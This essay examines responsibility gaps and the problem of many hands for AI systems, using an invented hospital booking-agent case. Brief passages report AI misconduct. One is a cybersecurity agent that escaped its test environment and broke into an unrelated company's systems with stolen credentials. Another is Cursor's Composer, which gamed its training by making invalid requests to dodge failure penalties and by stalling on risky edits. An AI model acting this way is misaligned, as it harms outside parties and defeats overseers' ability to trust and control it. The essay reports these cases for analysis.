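# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands in distributed AI systems

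## What it means to be responsible for a harm

Two problems can make it hard to say who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A *responsibility gap* occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning in use and so behave in ways that nobody can fully predict or control. The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about in 1980, is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Both problems depend on what "responsible" means, and a person can be responsible in one sense of the word but not in another.

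### A delayed scan

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent to book scans. The agent reads referral letters and fills the calendar by itself. One firm, the developer, built the language model inside the agent. A second firm configured the agent for hospitals by writing its instructions, connecting it to the patient records and setting the rules for priority. The hospital is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use, and its managers have asked a booking clerk to monitor the calendar. A family doctor refers a woman with signs of a spinal infection. He writes "urgent" in the body of the letter but leaves the priority box empty. The agent books her as a routine case for nineteen days later, and by the time of the scan she has lost some of the use of her legs.

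The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in 1968, and *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts his list to AI systems. The loosest sense is causal. For Porter and colleagues, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome; it need not be the only cause, or the main one. By that test, the model, the priority rules, the doctor's empty box and the hospital's choice to automate its bookings all caused the delay. The test does not determine who was at fault. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England advised its safety investigators in 2022 not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

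Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The clerk has the task of watching the calendar, and the hospital has a legal duty of care towards its patients. The agent also has a task, but on Porter and colleagues' account it has no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. They also ask whether a role is fair, meaning that it is clearly stated, suited to its setting, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the agent makes nine hundred bookings a day and the clerk's only instruction is to "keep an eye on" them, her role is neither clear nor achievable, and we can infer little about her from her missing one booking.

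Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong or a harm. Accountability, which is milder, is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes its definition of public accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The hospital's board can owe the patient a full account of those nineteen days without deserving blame for them. Porter and colleagues, however, follow the philosopher Gary Watson in calling people "morally accountable" when they deserve resentment or blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability.

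Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to suffer punishment for it. A patient who sues for negligence in a common-law country has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Under other rules, an employer can owe damages for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer for a defective product, without having been careless itself. So the hospital might have to pay for the clerk's slip even if its managers did everything properly.

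Active responsibility is the duty, before any harm occurs, to prevent it and see that things go well. The configuring firm's engineers had this duty when they chose which letters to test the agent on, and the hospital's managers had it when they decided how many people should watch the calendar. Active responsibility overlaps with role responsibility but is broader, since an engineer who notices a hazard outside her job description still ought to report it.

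### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the debate about AI, the control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what her act might lead to.

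In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people act involuntarily under compulsion or through ignorance, and that such acts call for pardon, and sometimes pity. An act is compelled when its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him off. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances of the act, as with a man who only wanted to show how a catapult worked and let it go off. Not knowing right from wrong does not earn pardon.

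In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential modern version of the control condition, which requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own, such as her ordinary deliberation, and that responds to reasons. The mechanism need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form a pattern that makes sense. She need not have been able to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces this last point to a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides by himself to do something, while Black, unnoticed, stands ready to force the decision if Jones wavers. Jones never wavers, and he seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

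Writers on AI mostly use a simpler test. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. In the hospital example, the two tests usually give the same result. If the clerk can see the bookings on her screen but cannot change them, she fails both, because the calendar would have been the same whatever reasons she saw for changing it.

Philosophers dispute whether knowledge is a condition of responsibility separate from control. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, adapts a case from Fischer and Ravizza in which a driver backs slowly out of his garage and kills a kitten that he had no reason to expect there. He controls the car, and we do not blame him. Alfred Mele objects that the driver does not *freely* kill the kitten, so his lack of freedom already explains why he is blameless. Montminy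 replies that the driver does freely back out, that backing out was wrong, and that only his ignorance of this excuses him. If Montminy is right, "we could not foresee it" and "we could not control it" are separate excuses. A firm with full power to withdraw its agent might still be excused by ignorance, and improving the off-switch would not remove that excuse.

The philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a harm. Some require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might follow. Others require only a general belief that someone might come to harm. No engineer could have foreseen this patient and this letter, but any of them could have foreseen that an agent reading free text will sometimes misjudge urgency, and that a sick person may then wait too long. If a general belief is enough, the knowledge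 condition is fairly easy to meet, and many apparent responsibility gaps disappear.

Someone can be negligent without actually foreseeing the harm. Suppose the firm that configured the agent never tested it on letters with an empty priority box. Nobody there knew of the fault, but a reasonable firm doing the same job would have checked, which is enough to show a breach of duty. Aristotle notes that lawgivers punish people whose ignorance comes from carelessness, since those people could have taken care, and double the penalty for drunken offenders. Montminy gives the example of a paramedic who cannot work a defibrillator. Given her training, she should know how, and if she failed to study, her blame for the patient's treatment derives from that earlier failure.

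Moral philosophers disagree more than lawyers do about whether "should have known" is enough for blame. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. On that view, the engineers who skipped the test are culpable only if one of them realised at some point that they ought not to skip it. Their opponents hold that a person is blameworthy if she should and could have known better, given her evidence and abilities. They cite George Sher's invented case of a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car during what is usually a quick school pick-up, gets caught up in a long dispute inside, and forgets the dog. She still seems to be to blame, even though she never chose to neglect it.

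A serious drawback of Zimmerman's view is that it would excuse many careless people in every walk of life, so it gives no reason to worry about AI in particular. If "should and could have known" is the right standard, a surprising failure creates a gap in culpability only if careful people in the same positions would also have missed it or could not have prevented it.

### Four gaps in one hospital

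Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is really a set of at least four problems with different causes.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, which gives people legitimate excuses for harm. For example, an automated driving system may be involved in a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps well before machine learning did. They expect people who can regularly escape blame to take less care, and victims to find it harder to get compensation.

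In a *moral accountability gap*, people lose the ability to explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain her own diagnosis to a patient. A *public accountability gap* concerns public bodies and the citizens they answer to. Case managers who met citizens face to face used to exercise most of the discretion in these bodies, but much of it has moved to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not say why the systems they ran for welfare programmes in some US states had gone wrong.

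The *active responsibility gap* arises when people lack the motivation or ability to meet their obligations. A manager may sincerely believe that the side effects of her product are none of her business. Others may know their obligations but be unable to meet them, such as soldiers who have too little training with a new AI weapon and a superior who wants results.

Each of these gaps can exist without the others. Suppose a test report had shown that the agent ignored the word "urgent" outside the priority box, and a manager at the configuring firm released the agent anyway. There is no culpability gap, because the manager knew about the flaw and could have delayed the release. But if the model is so opaque that nobody can tell the patient why her letter went to the routine queue when a similar one that morning did not, a moral accountability gap remains.

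Or suppose that everyone tested carefully, that a phrase no reasonable tester would have tried caused the fault, and that a perfect log shows how the booking was made. The staff can explain everything, and nobody deserves blame. If the hospital is public and its contract keeps the priority rules secret, the engineers may fully understand the delay while the patient's representatives never hear the explanation. Active responsibility can be missing even on a day when no patient is harmed, because each firm assumes that checking for urgent letters is the other's job.

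Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to grouping all these shortfalls under one term. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between our strong intuitions about how much responsibility there should be for a harm and the lesser amount that leading theories allow us to assign to anyone, alone or together. Rules that require explainable AI might improve public accountability without removing this mismatch. The hospital with the perfect log supports his view, since there is a complete explanation of the harm but no one to blame. It seems wise to follow him in using "responsibility gap" without a qualifier only when no one meets the conditions for responsibility, and to call the other shortfalls by their full names.

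### Gaps, many hands and missing evidence

A responsibility gap requires more than a harm for which no one is to blame. If a flood had shut down the scanner despite every reasonable precaution, the patient's delay would have been a misfortune, and few people would insist that someone be held responsible for it. The agent's mistake feels different, partly because we would blame a human clerk who filed an urgent letter as routine. Da Silva reports a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that includes this comparison.

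In a problem of many hands, several people may well meet the conditions for responsibility, each only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person. Many of those involved could have acted differently, so they shared responsibility for the harm.

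Responsibility spread across many people leaves a gap when each contribution is too small or too innocent to warrant much blame, but the harm still seems to warrant it. The hospital case might be an example, since the doctor skipped a box, the set of test letters was slightly inadequate, and the clerk was overstretched. Da Silva warns against equating responsibility gaps with the problem of many hands, because a gap can also arise among as few as three people.

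Sometimes a culprit exists but nobody can identify them. Suppose one engineer switched off the urgency check to save money, knowing the risk, and the system overwrote its log a week later. She met both conditions, and she is no less culpable because investigators can't identify her. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), thinks the usual concept is defective and would split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which at least separates problems of knowledge from problems of control. Better records would identify the engineer and help establish what each person did when many were involved, but they cannot supply a culprit where no one could have known the risk.

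People who want a culprit may also blame whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues describe the worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks", who bear all the legal liability when they follow a wrong recommendation from an AI system, even though developers and managers made most of the decisions behind it. At the invented hospital, the person blamed would probably be the clerk.

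Institutions can catch and correct AI failures only if someone has to explain what happened (accountability), someone compensates those harmed, and someone has both the duty and the power to change the cause (active responsibility). A culpability gap alone need not prevent this, since a hospital can compensate a patient and repair its priority rules without finding anyone to blame. But if accountability or active responsibility is missing, the fault may remain.

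## Why learning systems may leave no one responsible

The argument that learning machines leave a gap in culpability dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, treats moral and legal responsibility together and reasons in five steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives in the light of them.
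2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from its maker to its operator, because it states what the machine will do in normal use.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so no manual can state in advance what it will do.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to be responsible.
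5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that society faces a responsibility gap, which its traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge.

"Control" here covers both the control condition and the knowledge condition, and with most learning systems the missing part is knowledge.

Common knowledge can take the place of a printed manual. Matthias notes that everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns his house down while using one properly is fully responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead, because candles do not normally explode.

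Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover by remote control, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the twenty minutes a radio signal takes to arrive. Matthias would blame no one, and society would absorb the loss, as it absorbs others through taxes and insurance. But he worries that learning machines will produce more and more of these losses, which would threaten both society's moral framework and the legal concept of liability.

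### Four machines that learn

Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. This rover also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on data it gathered on Mars.

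An adaptive lift system in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this particular wait.

Another system is designed to diagnose lung cancer from biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to prevent false alarms, so some healthy patients receive a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose.

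The last example is an imagined, more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It adjusts its gait during use, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents, or nobody is responsible.

The galloping dog supports his argument better than the cancer system does, because the dog acquires a kind of behaviour that nobody gave it and that its manual would not have described. The cancer system need not learn anything after installation, and its designers chose which kind of error it would tend to make, so they could warn the clinic in the manual to expect false alarms.

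### From hand-written code to agents out of sight

Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program, explain it and correct it, so she is responsible for every error. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, she may not know in what order the program will search them, but she can still read the rules and repair a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights rather than in rules she can read, so she can find out what it will do only by testing it.

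Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can also remove the boundary between training and use. Lifts that learn this way must try new patterns to adapt to, say, a week-long conference on the 34th floor, so their designer must permit some errors while they are in use. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by variation and selection, puts a layer of machine-written code between the designer and her product. Finally, an autonomous agent acts where its maker cannot see it, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. As the maker's influence on the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings, including its users, grows.

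Today's language-model agents fit two of these descriptions. They run on neural networks, and the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of such models "often difficult to predict, even for developers". They also act out of their makers' sight. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a cybersecurity agent whose operator had disabled its safety classifiers to measure its raw ability. To get a better test score, the agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions, spanning four and a half days.

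The concern about systems that learn in use applies less directly to most language-model agents. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), they run on models whose weights stay fixed after training, because continual retraining is costly and complex. Such an agent can adapt only through its input, which includes its instructions and any memory it keeps. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) expected safety rules to prohibit learning that changes a system's behaviour after certification, especially where people could be physically hurt.

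An agent's behaviour can still change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks, using a memory system made by their own company. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a short rule into an external memory. Compared with its performance without the memory, the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often when the feedback on failures included the correct sequence of actions, and 1.6 times as often when the feedback was only "right" or "wrong".

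In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) kept records of earlier attempts in a small model's context, the text it reads before acting. The model's average success rate across four environments rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, a habit nobody had programmed.

Matthias's claim that no manual can describe a learning machine therefore holds in a modified form. A description of the booking agent as installed might be badly out of date after three months of stored experience. However, the agents that Tablan and colleagues tested store their lessons as plain-language rules about what to do in particular situations, so a person could read and correct them, as with an expert system. Nobody did so in the experiment, because software curated the memory. A firm that chooses not to read such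 rules has a weaker excuse than the maker of the lift.

Some developers do update a model's weights while people are using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. This is the closest current case to Matthias's lifts, although Cursor tested each version before releasing it.

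Composer's engineers had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to another program. The model therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The engineers found both behaviors and changed the training to correct them.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

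Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and has made no targeting error. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have told the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted that risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

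Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He rejects the comparison for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it.

The remaining candidate is the machine, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent. No existing weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way. If one could, we would have to care about its destruction as we care about a soldier's death, so sending it into battle in a soldier's place would no longer spare us that loss.

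Sparrow compares these weapons with child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He also holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He therefore concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, expects society to keep its learning machines and wants it to find a new way of dealing with the harm they cause.

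Sparrow grants that requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because combat will become too fast for human decisions and enemies will target the communication links.

The case for excusing the officer seems the weakest part of this argument. It depends on a strong sense in which the weapon could have chosen differently, and Sparrow admits that this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". Without that sense, the weapon is merely unpredictable, and Sparrow's own comparison with artillery implies that the officer is responsible. His comparison with child soldiers may not help either, because *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses a similar case to support the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that most of us would blame an officer who arms a child for any civilian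 deaths the child causes.

### Foreseeing an error and foreseeing its kind

Matthias moves too quickly from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of responsibility. A maker, like the hospital's engineers, may foresee a kind of error without being able to predict each case. In Matthias's own example, nobody can predict when a properly used candle will set fire to the curtains, yet he holds its user fully responsible, presumably because everyone knows that candles can start fires.

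Courts make the same distinction. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts a case in which a burning rat set off a gasoline explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court still imposed liability because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect when people used gasoline in that way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure or have known when it would come, but she knew when she decided to drive that she might have one.

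Suppose that the hospital's booking agent files an urgent letter as routine once in every 1,000 bookings, and that each error is independent of the others. For any single booking, the firm that configured the agent can be 99.9% confident that this will not happen. At nine hundred bookings a day, the agent makes 100,000 bookings in about sixteen weeks, and the expected number of errors is

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100.

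The standard deviation is about 10, so the total will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. The chance of no errors is 0.999 to the power of 100,000, which is less than one in 10^43. The firm can be practically certain that dozens of patients will have late scans, even though it cannot name any of them in advance.

Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He grants that a maker may know statistically how its machines will behave, for instance that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance. He answers that such a fact "is not a guarantee against errors" and so is no use in deciding who is responsible. But we usually hold people responsible for a risk without demanding a guarantee, as with the man with the candle. A firm that expects a hundred late scans can choose to send every letter containing the word "urgent" to a person, or to delay the release.

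In another footnote, he concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But the point about warnings doesn't seem so different. A maker who can describe a danger well enough to warn people about it, as product liability law often expects, knows what kind of harm may follow, even if it can't list every movement a learning machine will make.

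Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its maker does not choose the result of any roll but does shape the odds, and Hilbert would judge how responsible the maker is by what it knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results. He cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. OpenAI can therefore expect its product to talk to such people every week and can decide in advance how it should respond, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, or even that it answered any of them badly.

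A kind of error is harder to foresee when nobody has measured how often it occurs. If the booking agent errs once in 1,000 times, a test on 300 letters will find no errors about 74% of the time. The firm would need to test about 3,000 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The test letters must also resemble the ones doctors send. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, an early reply to Matthias, point out that this assumption is hard to justify. They add that even a mathematical proof that errors will be rare does not establish how severe they will be. A late scan may cause a patient a few days of worry or leave her without the use of her legs.

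Whether makers could have foreseen an error also depends on how broadly we describe it. Any machine may go wrong somehow, so if foreseeing that were enough, makers would be responsible for every failure. If they had to foresee the exact accident, such as this dog galloping into this child, they would never be responsible. A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, foreseeing that a robot that changes its own gait may run too fast indoors would have given the dog's maker a reason to limit its speed.

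By this test, developers can foresee a good deal about today's agents. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often read too much into what they have just observed, so anyone who gives an agent a memory has reason to check for that. Cursor's engineers may not have been able to list Composer's tricks in advance, but Jackson and colleagues treat models as generally good at cheating for reward, and monitoring caught one of the tricks. Matthias's gap remains if even a careful developer could not have usefully described the danger. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against the gap in most cases but concedes that there may be one when the consequences are unforeseeable.

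People do not always deserve blame for errors that they foresee. Suppose human clerks misfiled 300 urgent letters in every 100,000 bookings, and the agent would misfile only 100. Replacing the clerks would spare 200 patients a delay, and it is hard to see how the hospital's decision would wrong the 100 who still wait too long. Matthias similarly thinks society accepts the risks of a technology like the cancer system because it expects the benefits to be greater.

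Still, somebody at the hospital made the decision and can be asked to justify it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that treating statistical errors as inevitable can displace responsibility for them. It also notes that with better tools, failing to prevent a bug once considered inevitable can become negligent.

In a September 2023 interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, Matthias said that the responsibility gap was widening into an "abyss" as people brought more unpredictable AI into their lives, but also that "AI is not our main problem". He saw a wider crisis of responsibility, and his examples included Apple's dispute over €13 billion in tax and chemical companies that had held off regulation of long-lasting pollutants. His complaint was that rich and powerful organisations can ignore rules that bind everyone else, which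 is different from the problem of unpredictable machines he described in 2004.

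## How responsibility is divided among many contributors

Matthias's argument would apply even if a single person had built the learning machine. But most harms from AI systems involve many people and firms, and dividing responsibility among many contributors was already difficult before learning machines existed.

### Officials and their excuses

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, wrote about the problem of many hands among officials of the modern state. People usually respond to it by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or by blaming everyone collectively. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he proposed judging each official's own part instead.

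Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to holding leaders responsible for harms they could not have prevented, because they may suffer unfairly or may "take responsibility" without losing anything. He also objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. He expects sanctions to work badly when they target things that people could not reasonably believe they were responsible for. He accepts fining an organisation or condemning its conduct, but not as the only response.

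In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. One official can be more responsible than another, but Thompson separates these degrees of responsibility from the proportionate shares of compensation that the law may assign. It seems to follow that finding a second culprit need not make the first any less blameworthy.

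Much of Thompson's work consists of rejecting bad excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in organisations, which can easily replace people. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to produce it. Suppose the firm that configured the hospital's booking agent needed one manager's signature to release it, and two managers were willing to sign. The one who signed cannot use her colleague as an excuse, because her signature would have been necessary if he had been unwilling.

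Thompson rejects a plea of ignorance if the ignorance was deliberate, or if an executive should have foreseen the kind of mistake that was made, as when a drilling crew has strong incentives to finish quickly. Officials who plead that they "had no choice" usually had a choice between unattractive options. Thompson suggests that before the Gulf oil spill, regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling but could have insisted on more spending on safety.

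He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but it may be easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, nobody at the hospital or its suppliers caused the patient's disability alone, but particular people decided which letters to test.

Thompson concedes that this method has a limit. After everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm may still exceed the sum of what they did wrong. He then proposes giving particular people the job of monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it or recommending changes, so that if they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved. These overseers also have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because they learn most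 from insiders on whom they may come to depend.

Thompson still wants investigators to look for individual errors, partly to distinguish them from structural defects. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands this reasoning but thinks that avoiding blame made the report less useful to decision makers.

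His remedy works best where somebody has the authority to appoint overseers and make them listen. Somebody usually has that authority within a government department or an oil company, but the hospital, the configuring firm and the model's developer have no common superior.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

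The barrier of *many hands* exists at several levels. No single person makes all the decisions in a software company, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, select the best of many trained models and monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow during model selection. Many teams also start from a model that another company has trained, which adds another large group of contributors. Even so, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge".

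The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards for which nobody is responsible. In machine learning, a bug can also be a mistaken premise. For example, a team may assume that photographs of faces reveal who is a criminal. Its program may run exactly as written, but the fault lies in the team's decision to attempt the task at all.

People may also *blame the computer*, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Statistics can make this more tempting. If a tumour detector is 94% accurate, as promised, its makers may treat each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. They may also blame chance, since just changing the order of the training examples can noticeably alter how well the detector performs. But a developer who knows this can train the detector several times and compare the results.

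The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some refuse outside audits, citing trade secrecy. Others say the user misused the product, as Tesla has done after accidents involving Autopilot.

People can overcome some of these barriers by refusing to accept them as excuses. Many computer scientists, for example, treated discriminatory results as something to correct, when they could have dismissed them as bugs or as an inherent property of machine learning. The problem of many hands is harder to overcome, because contributors who are willing to answer for a harm may not know which of them should.

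### When only the group knows enough

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more narrowly than Thompson, for whom the responsible individuals are difficult to find. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they mean a situation in which "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of its members can.

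A group can meet the knowledge condition even when no member does. Van de Poel and his co-authors explain, in a passage that appears in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, that people may be able to foresee a harm by combining what they know, even if none of them could foresee it alone. Suppose the developer knows that its model gives an empty form field more weight than the text of a letter, and the hospital knows that its doctors often leave the priority box empty. They could predict that urgent letters will end up in the routine queue only by combining these facts.

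TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, teaching material for engineers, describes a fire brigade whose outfits use a promising new material. The material turns out to become carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies. The actions of four people, including the director who hired the designer, led to the death, but none of them seems responsible.

The example needs more detail before it supports that conclusion. If nobody had reason to suspect the reaction, the brigade as a group could not have foreseen it either, and the death was a misfortune. If the designer had read that the material reacts with detergents, and the cleaner knew which powder he used, the group did have the knowledge. But then we would want to know why the designer never asked how the brigade washed its outfits.

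The same goes for the hospital. If a reasonable developer would have asked its customers which fields they leave blank, this developer was negligent, and whoever should have asked is partly to blame. The situation that van de Poel and his co-authors describe arises only if every member asked everything a reasonable person in that position would ask. That can happen, but it should be rarer than harms that merely have many causes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise call general claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility in such cases "too quick".

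It is also unclear whether a hospital and its suppliers form a collective. Van de Poel and his co-authors count organised groups and people acting jointly as collectives, along with groups that have no shared aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. We can hardly expect firms to do this if they do not know of one another.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that the causes of a harm include "many things" as well as many people. A faulty sensor, interacting with the aircraft's software, may have contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610. The fault may lie entirely outside the AI, so an investigator has to find out who made and maintained each part, and who checked that the parts worked together.

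Coeckelbergh also stresses that people contribute at different times. Software may pass through several companies over many years, and a face recognition program written for doctors may end up with the police. Its original programmers could have tested it carefully for medical use without considering what would happen if it identified the wrong suspect. He accepts that responsibility is distributed in such cases, but notes that this leaves open how much each person bears. Some contributors also have an interest in misrepresenting what they did.

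### Along the supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that studies of accountability have focused too much on single organisations. AI systems increasingly depend on services that different companies control. A customer sends data to a provider's servers and receives an answer, but the provider controls the model and can change or withdraw it.

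Suppose that the hospital's booking agent has six contributors:

| Contributor | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, which sold old referral letters | Where the letters came from and how its staff labelled them | The selection and labels in future sales |
| Developer of the base model | How it trained the model and how the model performs on general tests | The model and the terms of use |
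| Fine-tuning firm, which trained the model further on those letters | Its own training method and test results | The extra training, but not the base model |
| Hosting company, which runs the model on its servers | Which version is running, and how heavily customers use it | Whether and how the service runs |
| Application firm, which configured the agent | The instructions, the priority rules and the connection to patient records | All of these, and the choice of model |
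| Hospital, as the user | How its doctors write letters and what happens to its patients | Staffing, the referral form, and whether to use the agent |

The hospital knows that doctors leave the priority box empty, but only the developer can change how the model reads a letter, and the developer has never seen the hospital's letters.

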